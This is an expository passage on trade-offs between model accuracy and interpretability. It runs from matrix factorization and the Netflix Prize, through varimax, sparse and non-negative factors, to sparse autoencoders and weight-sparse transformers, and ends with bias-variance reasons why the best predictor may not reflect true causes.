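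One remedy is to compare predicted ratings instead of factor lists, since training determines only the predictions. Another is to train with cosine similarity from the start. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues for forcing every item's list to have length 1 during training, to prevent rescaling. This usually works when a model has many items pointing in varied directions, but the stated proof has a gap. Two items at $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ can be rescaled to $(0.87, 0.5)$ and $(0.87, -0.5)$, which raises their similarity from 0 to 0.5 while both lists still have length 1.

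### The Netflix Prize

Factor models became famous through a competition. In 2006 Netflix, then a company that rented DVDs by post, offered \$1 million to the first team to beat its own rating predictor, Cinematch, by 10%. It released 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 customers of 17,770 films, about 1% of the possible customer-film pairs. Netflix scored entries by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error in stars.

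Netflix held back about 2.8 million further ratings and split them randomly into two halves, a quiz set and a test set. Teams could see their error on the quiz set, and their error on the test set decided the winner. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) reports quiz-set errors for many of the winning team's models, and *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) gives the final result.

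| Model | Quiz-set RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch | 0.9514 | – |
| Viewer and film averages, adjusted for date and rating habits | 0.9278 | 2.5% |
| Best single factor model (2,000 factors) | 0.8762 | 7.9% |
| Boosted trees blending 24 models | 0.8664 | 8.9% |
| Boosted trees blending 454 models | 0.8603 | 9.6% |
| Winning entry | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

The model in the second row ignores viewers' individual tastes. It predicts ratings from how generous each viewer is and how well liked each film is, yet it beat Netflix's commercial system. Much of its accuracy came from an odd variable, the number of ratings a customer entered on the same day, which cut the error from 0.9555 to 0.9278. Koren hypothesizes that people who rate many films in one sitting do so long after watching them, when some films are remembered mainly by viewers who loved them and others mainly by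 viewers who hated them. If so, the variable tracks which films people choose to rate. Koren suggests removing its effect before making recommendations.

No single model in Koren's report reached the 10% target, so on this evidence the last two percentage points required a blend. The number of models in the winning entry is hard to determine, because the 454 in the table are those for which the team had the predictions it needed to train that particular blend, and the blends then became ingredients of the final one. Most of the 454 added very little to the best of them. A subset of 75, picked one at a time for their contribution, had an error of 0.8606, only 0.0003 worse than the full set.

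Some models in the Netflix Prize ensemble were deliberately less accurate on their own than they could have been. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009) explain in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that only the ensemble's error counted, so they stopped training each model when it most improved the existing blend. For large ensembles, this often meant training past the point where the model's own error was lowest. Koren did the same with factor models. The factors in such a model are harder to interpret because they were tuned to complement a hundred other models.

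When the team won an interim prize in 2007 with a blend of 107 results, the blogger glinden (2007) complained in *bellkor ensemble for recommendations* that the method was difficult to explain and would probably overfit. The first complaint seems fair, but the final entry did not overfit. Its RMSE on the test set was 0.8567, against 0.9525 for Cinematch, again an improvement of 10.1%. The runner-up had the same test error to four decimal places but lost because it submitted its entry twenty minutes later, as Feuerverger and colleagues recount.

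### What the team saw in its factors

Koren and colleagues plotted selected films on the first two factors of the Netflix data and thought that anyone who knew the films would see a clear meaning in the factors. Factor 1 ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films aimed at men or teenagers, such as *Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason*, to serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. Factor 2 ran from quirky independent films like *Punch-Drunk Love* to mainstream ones like *Armageddon*.

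The plot is good evidence that ratings contain information about genre and audience, since the training program was given neither, but it is weaker evidence for these two particular axes. Koren and colleagues note that *Kill Bill* is in the independent, lowbrow corner and *The Sound of Music* is in the opposite one. If we rotate the plot by 45 degrees, one axis runs from arty violence to wholesome musicals, and the other from lowbrow blockbusters to serious independent films. Those labels sound just as natural, and the rotated model makes the same predictions. Neighbouring films stay together under any rotation, but the names of the axes depend on which rotation the analyst plots.

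Two factors also cannot describe much of an accurate model. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are next to each other in the plot, and separating them takes a third factor. In one version of Koren's factor model, prediction error fell from 0.8914 with 20 factors to 0.8814 with 200, and the most accurate version had 2,000. Koren and colleagues say some factors may be completely uninterpretable.

### What Netflix used

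*Big & Personal*, by Amatriain, gives Netflix's own account of how it used the work that won the 2007 interim prize. Netflix examined the winners' source code and picked out the two best of the 107 methods, a factor model and a restricted Boltzmann machine (a neural network with a layer of hidden on/off units). The factor model alone had an RMSE of 0.8914, and a simple weighted blend of the two had about 0.88. That blend was about 7.5% better than Cinematch, and the blend of all 107 was 8.43% better, so two methods gave nearly nine tenths of the improvement. Netflix's engineers adapted the two methods to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and put them into service.

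Netflix did not adopt the winning entry of 2009. It tested some of the entry's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then, predicting star ratings was also less important to Netflix, because it was moving to streaming and wanted to rank films by how likely a member was to play and enjoy them.

Netflix's two decisions favoured cheaper models, though people sometimes describe them as a victory for simple ones. Amatriain does not mention readability as a reason for either decision, and the two methods Netflix kept are not readable. Where Netflix wanted members to understand a recommendation, it used separate algorithms to show supporting facts, such as related programmes they had watched.

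There may not have been much room left to improve accuracy. People rate the same film differently on different days, which limits how well any model can predict their ratings. Amatriain puts that limit fairly close to the prize threshold.

### Varimax rotation

Since every rotation of the factors predicts equally well, an analyst can choose the most readable one for free. Psychologists have done this since the 1930s with test scores, hoping to find factors such as verbal and mathematical ability. The most popular method is varimax, which Kaiser introduced in 1958. For SVD scores $U$, whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, it amounts to finding the rotation $R$ that maximises

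$$\sum_{i}\sum_{f} \big[(UR)_{if}\big]^4.$$

A rotation preserves the sum of squares in a row but can change the sum of fourth powers. The sum of fourth powers is about 0.5 for the row $(0.71, 0.71)$ and 1 for $(1, 0)$, so varimax favours rows with a few large entries and many near zero.

The SVD's scores are $(0.71, 0.71)$ for the comedy fan and $(0.71, -0.71)$ for the thriller fan. Varimax rotates them by 45 degrees to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. When we adjust the film weights to compensate, they become exactly $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, the two tastes. Varimax recovers the same tastes from three comedy fans and one thriller fan, even though that audience changed the SVD's directions. We had to rotate the viewers' scores rather than the film directions, because rotated film directions would have stayed at right angles, and the two tastes are not at right angles.

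For decades statisticians objected that rotating the factors only made them look tidier. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that if the true factors follow bell curves, all rotations fit the data equally well. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that this result applies only to bell curves. Maxwell proved in 1860 that the bell curve is the only distribution for which a set of independent variables looks the same after every rotation. With any other distribution, the shape of the cloud of data points can show where the axes belong.

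Varimax needs factors with high kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher value typically means heavy tails. Rohe and Zeng prove that if the viewers' true factor values are independent of each other and each has a kurtosis above 3, an SVD of the centred data followed by varimax recovers those values as the data set grows, apart from the order and signs of the factors. The theorem allows for noisy data that are mostly zeros.

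Sparse factors satisfy the kurtosis condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that equals zero more than five sixths of the time (but not always) has a kurtosis above 3. For example, if 10% of viewers enjoy comedies and the rest are indifferent, the variance is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean is 0.0657, and the kurtosis is $0.0657/0.0081 \approx 8.1$. For yes/no factors, the condition holds when fewer than 21% or more than 79% of people have the trait.

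People can also check the kurtosis condition by eye. Thurstone, who pioneered these methods, never interpreted a factor before looking at plots of each pair of factors. He looked for most points near the centre and the rest in two streaks. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in data on which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Varimax rotated eight components so that the streaks lay along the axes, which means most articles scored near zero on most factors.

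Independence is harder to justify. It fails when each viewer belongs to exactly one group, because a comedy fan then can't also be a thriller fan. Rohe and Zeng show that varimax still works for groups like these if the analyst doesn't subtract averages, which is why it worked on our two viewers.

Independent component analysis, a related method, looks for independent, non-bell-shaped directions without using varimax. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) applies it to the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. After the transformation, most entries in a word's list are close to zero. The cosine similarity of two words is then a sum with a few large terms, each representing a meaning the words share.

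### Factors that can only add

Non-negative factorization requires every number in both matrices to be zero or more. A factor can then add to a predicted rating but never cancel what another factor has added.

This is enough to recover the comedy fan's and the thriller fan's tastes exactly. A component that combines $\alpha$ parts comedy and $\beta$ parts thriller has film weights $(\alpha, \alpha+\beta, \beta)$, so neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ can be negative. The comedy fan's ratings contain no thriller and must be a sum of components. Since nothing in that sum can cancel, any component used in it must have $\beta = 0$, which makes it pure comedy. By the same argument, the other component is pure thriller. Only the components' order and scale remain free.

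The argument relies on viewers with only one taste. Suppose instead that one viewer is three quarters comedy fan, with ratings $(0.75, 1, 0.25)$, and the other is three quarters thriller fan, with $(0.25, 1, 0.75)$. The constraint still rules out some factors, but it allows the two pure tastes, the viewers' own mixed ratings, and everything in between.

Non-negative factors were used in the Netflix Prize. *Collaborative Filtering via Ensembles of Matrix Factorizations* (Wu, 2007) combined them with two other kinds of factor model and beat Cinematch by more than 6%. That figure is for the whole combination, so we can't tell from it how much the constraint reduced accuracy. Non-negative factors are also awkward to combine with the usual practice of subtracting averages first, because below-average ratings then become negative.

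### Fewer variables, or real ones

Another way to make components readable is to limit how many variables each one uses. Varimax is based on the assumption that the components become sparse after the right rotation, and rotating them doesn't change the fit. Most modern "sparse PCA" is based on the stronger assumption that the leading components are sparse without rotation, and forcing them to be sparse makes the fit worse.

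In the film example, the SVD's best single direction is $(1,2,1)$, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the direction can include only two films, the best one is about $(1, 1.62, 0)$ and the error rises to 1.38. This direction is closer to a real taste, but $(0, 1.62, 1)$ gives the same error, so with one sparse component the choice between comedy and thriller is arbitrary.

CUR goes further, joining actual columns $C$ and rows $R$ of the data with a small matrix $U$ of weights. With one film and one viewer, the best choice is film 2 and either fan, and the squared error is 1.75. For CUR methods that pick the columns and rows at random, favouring those that contribute most to the leading SVD directions, there is a standard guarantee. With high probability,

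$$\|A - CUR\| \;\le\; (2+\varepsilon)\,\|A - A_k\|,$$

where $A_k$ is the best matrix of rank $k$ and the bars denote the square root of the total squared error. In squared terms the error may therefore be a little over four times the best possible. The guarantee also requires more than $k$ columns and rows, on the order of $k \log k / \varepsilon^2$ of each. Part of the price of real columns is therefore that the reader has more of them to look at.

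### Why the cost is certain in one sense and can still be zero

The table gives the lowest squared error for the two viewers under each constraint.

| Constraint | One component | Two components |
|---|---|---|
| None (SVD) | 1 | 0 |
| Varimax rotation | 1 | 0 |
| Non-negative | 1 | 0 |
| At most two films per component | 1.38 | 0 |
| Actual films and viewers (CUR) | 1.75 | 0 |

By the Eckart-Young theorem, no entry in a column could be lower than the one in the top row. A constraint only removes candidates, so a readable compression can't have a lower reconstruction error than the best unrestricted one of the same rank.

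A constraint doesn't reduce accuracy if one of the best solutions already satisfies it. With two components, the tastes $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ fit the ratings perfectly, contain no negative numbers, use two films each and match the ratings of actual viewers. With one component, the best solution, $(1,2,1)$, is non-negative but uses all three films, so only requiring sparsity would reduce accuracy.

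The theorem covers only how well components reproduce a matrix we already have. When a model predicts new ratings, a constraint can reduce the error. Suppose the comedy fan is indifferent to film 3, but a slip on a rating slider records −0.2 instead of 0. Two unrestricted components reproduce the −0.2 exactly. Two non-negative components can't go below the true value of 0, so they fit the recorded data slightly worse but the viewer's real taste better. The penalty in the rating model works similarly. It raises the error on known ratings, and analysts use it because it lowers the error on unknown ones.

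### When the constraint is false

A constraint helps only if it is roughly true of whatever produced the data. When it is false, the damage sometimes shows up in the fit. Take four films: an old comedy, a new comedy, a new thriller and an old thriller. Four viewers like, respectively, comedies, new films, thrillers and old films:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 1&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

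Exactly one of the comedy fan and the thriller fan likes each film, and the same is true of the fan of new films and the fan of old films. The last row therefore equals the first plus the third minus the second, so an SVD reproduces the whole matrix with three components. Non-negative factorization can't subtract, so it needs four components to fit the matrix exactly and leaves an error if limited to three.

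Varimax gives no such warning, because every rotation fits equally well. Suppose half of all viewers like comedies, half like thrillers, and the two tastes are independent. Each taste has a kurtosis of 1, well below 3. If we score each taste as +1 or −1, the four kinds of viewer are at the corners of a square, and varimax turns the square by 45 degrees. One resulting factor separates people who like both genres from people who like neither, and the other separates people who like only comedies from people who like only thrillers. Half of the scores on each factor are zero, so the wrong factors look simpler than the true ones.

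An analyst can still catch this mistake without knowing the true tastes. The rotated factors have a kurtosis of 2, whereas factors that met Rohe and Zeng's condition would have a kurtosis above 3. When one factor is plotted against the other, every point lies on an axis, much like Thurstone's streaks, but no points lie near the centre.

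## Compressed features inside neural networks, and the price of sparse ones

The film examples never had more tastes than components to represent them, but a neural network may have to track far more properties of its input than it has room for. Each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. In a language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, this list may have a few thousand entries. The text could have many more properties that help with prediction, such as being in French or citing a court case. Researchers call these properties features, so a feature here is something the network has worked out from its inputs, not one of the inputs themselves.

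Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. This can work if only a few features are active at once.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features: French text, legal text and computer code. Give each one a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

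$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and $-\tfrac12$ with either of the others, so each other active feature lowers the reading by $\tfrac12$. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

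| Active features | Readings (French, legal, code) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and legal | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature the answer is exactly right. With two, the right features show up at half strength, and with three, everything cancels.

How well this arrangement works depends on how often features occur together. If each is active independently with probability $p$, the triangle's expected squared error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. Without the ReLU, the lowest possible error with two dimensions is $p(1-p)$, which comes from storing two features and always guessing $p$ for the third. For $p = 0.05$ the errors are 0.004 and 0.048, so the triangle's error is about one-twelfth as large. The errors are equal at $p = \tfrac13$, and the triangle is worse for more common features.

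Recording this layer's activations gives a matrix with two columns. Its SVD has at most two directions, so it can't recover all three features, and it may not recover any. If the features are equally common and occur one at a time, the singular values are equal, so any two perpendicular directions are a valid result. Rotating the directions worked for the film tastes, but it doesn't help here because there are still only two.

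### Where the idea comes from

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition, which earlier researchers had only speculated about. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and recover it through a ReLU. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were absent. When all were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

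For a network without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $I_i$ is its importance. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. With three equally important features, the triangle costs $0 + 1.5$, while dropping one feature costs only $1 + 0$. A ReLU changes the sums because negative interference costs nothing when one feature is active at a time.

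In a wide layer the overlaps can be much smaller than ½, because a space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. These small overlaps still add up when many features are active. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that can read back every combination of $k$ active features needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as $k^2$.

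These results show that superposition can arise, but they don't measure how much of it a large language model contains. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Singular vectors of the weights

Researchers also apply the SVD to a network's weights, which requires no data. Most language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. One matrix in each head determines what it copies. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) factors this matrix for the heads of CLIP, a model that links images with text. Each pair of singular vectors gives a direction the head reads from and a direction it writes to, and the singular value gives the strength of the connection. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies the SVD to attention heads and to the layers between them, to look for separate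 functions inside one component.

These directions have a clearer meaning than the components of a dataset, since the first is the input that the head amplifies most. But they are still at right angles, and there are still no more of them than the matrix's rank. Imagine a head that reads each of the three triangle features along its own direction and writes it back along the same one. Its matrix is

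$$w_1w_1^T + w_2w_2^T + w_3w_3^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are equal again, so the SVD's directions are arbitrary even though the head has three clear functions. Whether singular vectors match features in a real model therefore has to be tested. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues on this question for the matrices that determine which positions a head copies from.

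### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops both of the SVD's restrictions. It can have many more directions than the layer has dimensions, and they can be at any angle, but it may use only a few of them for any one input. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

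Here $x$ is the layer's list of activations. The encoder computes a score for every direction, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining direction by its score and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2$. Older versions use a ReLU instead of TopK and add a penalty on the total size of the scores.

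The triangle shows why sparsity can succeed where the SVD fails. If every text has one active feature, at varying strengths, the activations lie along three rays. An SAE with three directions and $k=1$ can reproduce all the activations exactly only if its directions are the true feature directions. On a real model, researchers then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

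### What the reconstruction loses

The largest SAE in Gao and colleagues' study had 16 million directions. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the usual fidelity measure, which runs from 0% for setting the activations to zero to 100% for leaving them unchanged. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because setting the activations to zero does so much damage.

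The share of variance explained can mislead in a similar way. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten language models. In many of them, a few huge activations put most of the variance along the first principal component. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component. Both figures are possible because the variance outside that component is only about 0.1% of the total.

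Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short extra round of training that targeted the language model's predictions as well as its activations significantly reduced the loss. Scores on tests of the features themselves rose in some cases and fell in others.

Small networks can use an SAE's reconstruction with little or no loss of accuracy. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) put an SAE near the end of networks that classify rows of a table, then retrained the last layer to work from the reconstruction. The final prediction is a weighted sum of SAE features, and a program looks for a short rule to describe each feature. On seven data sets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight) was at most 0.001 below that of the original network, and on five of them it was slightly higher. It is less certain that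 the predictions are readable, because an average prediction on a forest-cover data set used 115 features, and the rules often describe only part of what activates a feature.

An SAE normally serves as a post-hoc explanation of a language model, so the loss indicates how much the explanation leaves out. It lowers accuracy in use only if someone runs the reconstructed model in place of the original.

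### Different features from different seeds

Training an SAE starts from random numbers generated from a value called a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000.

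Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were still meaningful. For example, one feature's label, about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, predicted well which texts would activate it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

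Part of the reason seems to be that features can rotate within a shared space. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable features often reflect a low-dimensional space that reappears in every run, but is split into different directions each time. They also found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

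Delisle and Tan found an important exception. They measured a feature's importance by deleting it from the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the language model's predictions got. In five of their ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The cause was the dominant first component. An SAE can represent the vector $(2, 0)$ with one feature along the first axis, or with two features, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$, whose second entries cancel. Another run might use $(1, 0.2)$ and $(1, -0.2)$. TopK training does not favor any of these as long as the number of active features stays within the limit. If a researcher deletes $(1, 0.5)$, the remaining feature adds a false $-0.5$ to the second entry, and the model's predictions get worse. The deleted feature therefore looks important,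 although the language model may have no such feature.

A small penalty on the size of the scores mostly removes this problem, because one aligned feature needs a smaller total than two that partly cancel. On GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Delisle and Tan's other remedy is to remove the first component before training and add it back afterwards, which improved reconstruction in the affected models. But across all features, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%.

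### Is a labelled feature what the network uses?

To test whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common.

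Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping every decoder direction close to its random starting point. These scored nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on how accurately labels predicted activation (0.87 against 0.90) and on whether editing a feature changed the intended fact and nothing else (0.73 against 0.72). The similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a unit-length direction to have a learned component of length 0.6. When the directions were completely fixed, one type of SAE scored 0.57–0.62 on the editing test, compared with 0.72–0.74 after normal training. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

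Explanations that connect features across layers have a related weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a tool that replaces a network's internal steps with sparse features. In a toy network with known workings, the tool could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations, which gave the same output but hid the intermediate steps.

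Some analyses may not need a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons between attention layers give a set of features as sparse as an SAE's, and they use these neurons to trace how a model produces particular outputs. If so, new directions seemed necessary at least partly because of how researchers had been using the neurons.

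### Transformers with almost no connections

All these methods try to explain a network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained networks at OpenAI to be readable, which directly tests the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

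To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it to a set standard with every other neuron or channel frozen at its average activation. The size of this circuit is the number of non-zero weights connecting its parts, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the sizes across tasks. For models that predicted code equally well, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, whose weights are mostly non-zero).

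The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so the signal gets weaker as a list gets longer. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

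### How the trade-off moved with scale

When Gao and colleagues made models sparser while keeping the total number of weights fixed, including the zeros, the circuits got smaller but the predictions got worse. Making the models wider improved the whole trade-off curve. With the same number of non-zero weights but more possible positions for them, the models predicted better and had smaller circuits. This makes sense because a wider network can represent anything the narrower one could, with fewer connections per neuron.

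A developer can recover the lost accuracy by using a larger model, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks, and the chip's other processing units can do only about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. The researchers also had difficulty keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

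A possible way around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. In a preliminary test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent quotation marks in related ways, but the test covered only one simple behaviour.

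### Whether small circuits are the real ones

A small circuit can do a task differently from how the full model does it. Suppose a neuron outside the circuit has an activation of 0 on half of all texts and 2 on the other half. The search freezes it at its average, 1, a value it never takes. The circuit might work well at 1 but badly at 0 or 2, which would mean the neuron matters and the search missed it. A stricter test would replace the neuron's activation with values from other texts, and Gao and colleagues found that their circuits had much more trouble passing it. But they showed that deleting a circuit from the full model badly damages its performance on the task, so the circuits are at least necessary. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces their main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true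 computations.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing tasks in advance. They set a single weight to zero, find the places in ordinary text where the predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then test the rule on new text. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes no more than 25%.

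By the strictest count, 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models had a short description that held up on new text. In a second pair of models with the same design, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse version and 1.5% for the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, it was 0.4%. Sparse training therefore made individual weights much easier to describe, but even in the best case, most non-zero weights had no such description.

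## Why the best predictor need not match the causes

Even a complete description of a network's weights would show only how the network predicts. The reader would still have to compare the model with a specification, which the most accurate model available may not match. With limited data, leaving out a real cause can improve the predictions. Variables that don't cause the outcome can also predict it very well.

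### Noise, bias and variance

Shmueli separates explanatory from predictive modelling. An explanatory modeller uses the data to test a theory and wants the fitted function to match the theory's function as closely as possible. A predictive modeller wants accurate predictions for new cases and uses the fitted function only to get them.

The two goals conflict in the formula for expected error. Suppose the outcome for a case with inputs $x$ is $f(x)$ plus random noise, and $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction of a model fitted to a random sample. Under squared error,

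$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Noise is the error that would remain if we knew $f$ exactly. Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible samples. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. An explanatory modeller tries to remove the bias, because bias means the model has the wrong form. A predictive modeller cares only about the total error, and will accept some bias if doing so reduces the variance by more.

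Suppose an outcome has two uncorrelated causes, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The noise variance is 1, and the second cause has a true coefficient of 0.1. With 50 cases, the estimate of that coefficient has a variance of $1/50 = 0.02$, so including the second cause adds 0.02 to the expected squared error. Leaving it out adds a squared bias of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Estimating the first coefficient adds 0.02 in both cases, so the expected squared error is 1.04 for the true model, which includes both causes, and 1.03 for the model that omits the second.

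The wrong model predicts better because 50 cases are too few to measure such a small effect. The estimate's standard error is 0.14, which is larger than the coefficient. In about 24% of samples the estimate is negative, so the "true" model gets the direction of the second cause's effect wrong. The wrong model sets the coefficient to zero, which is always an error but never one of more than 0.1.

Shmueli gives the general condition for linear regression. Leaving out $q$ variables lowers the expected error when

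$$q\sigma^2 > \beta_2' X_2'(I-H_1)X_2\beta_2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The right side takes the part of the omitted variables' contribution that the remaining variables can't reproduce, squares it and adds it up over the sample. In the example, the condition is $1 > 50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$. With 200 cases the right side would be 2, and the true model would predict better.

Correlation between the causes makes the problem worse. If the two causes have a correlation of 0.9, the first accounts for 81% of the second's variance, and the right side shrinks to 19% of its former size. Even a coefficient of 0.3 is then worth dropping with 50 cases, since $50 \times 0.09 \times 0.19 = 0.86$. Dropping the second cause shifts most of its effect to the first cause's coefficient. If that coefficient is truly 0.5, the smaller model will on average estimate it as $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.77$.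 Anyone who interpreted the better predictor causally would overstate the first cause's effect by about half and conclude that the second has none.

More data would fix both of these examples, but a model with plenty of data can still predict well from variables that do not cause the outcome. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, imagine a teacher who wants to know how long each student studied. Studying raises grades, so the teacher can fit a regression that predicts hours from grades. The regression may work well, and data from a million more students would make it more precise, but giving a student five extra points would still not change how long that student had studied.

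Shmueli therefore treats predictive accuracy and explanatory power as two separate dimensions, and every model has some of each. Ptolemaic astronomy was useful for navigation at sea long after astronomers had rejected its account of the planets. An accurate black box can still help a theorist by showing roughly how predictable the outcome is. If a causal model predicts almost as well as the black box, there may be little left to explain, but if it predicts much worse, the theory is probably missing something.

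### A forecast that survives losing its genes

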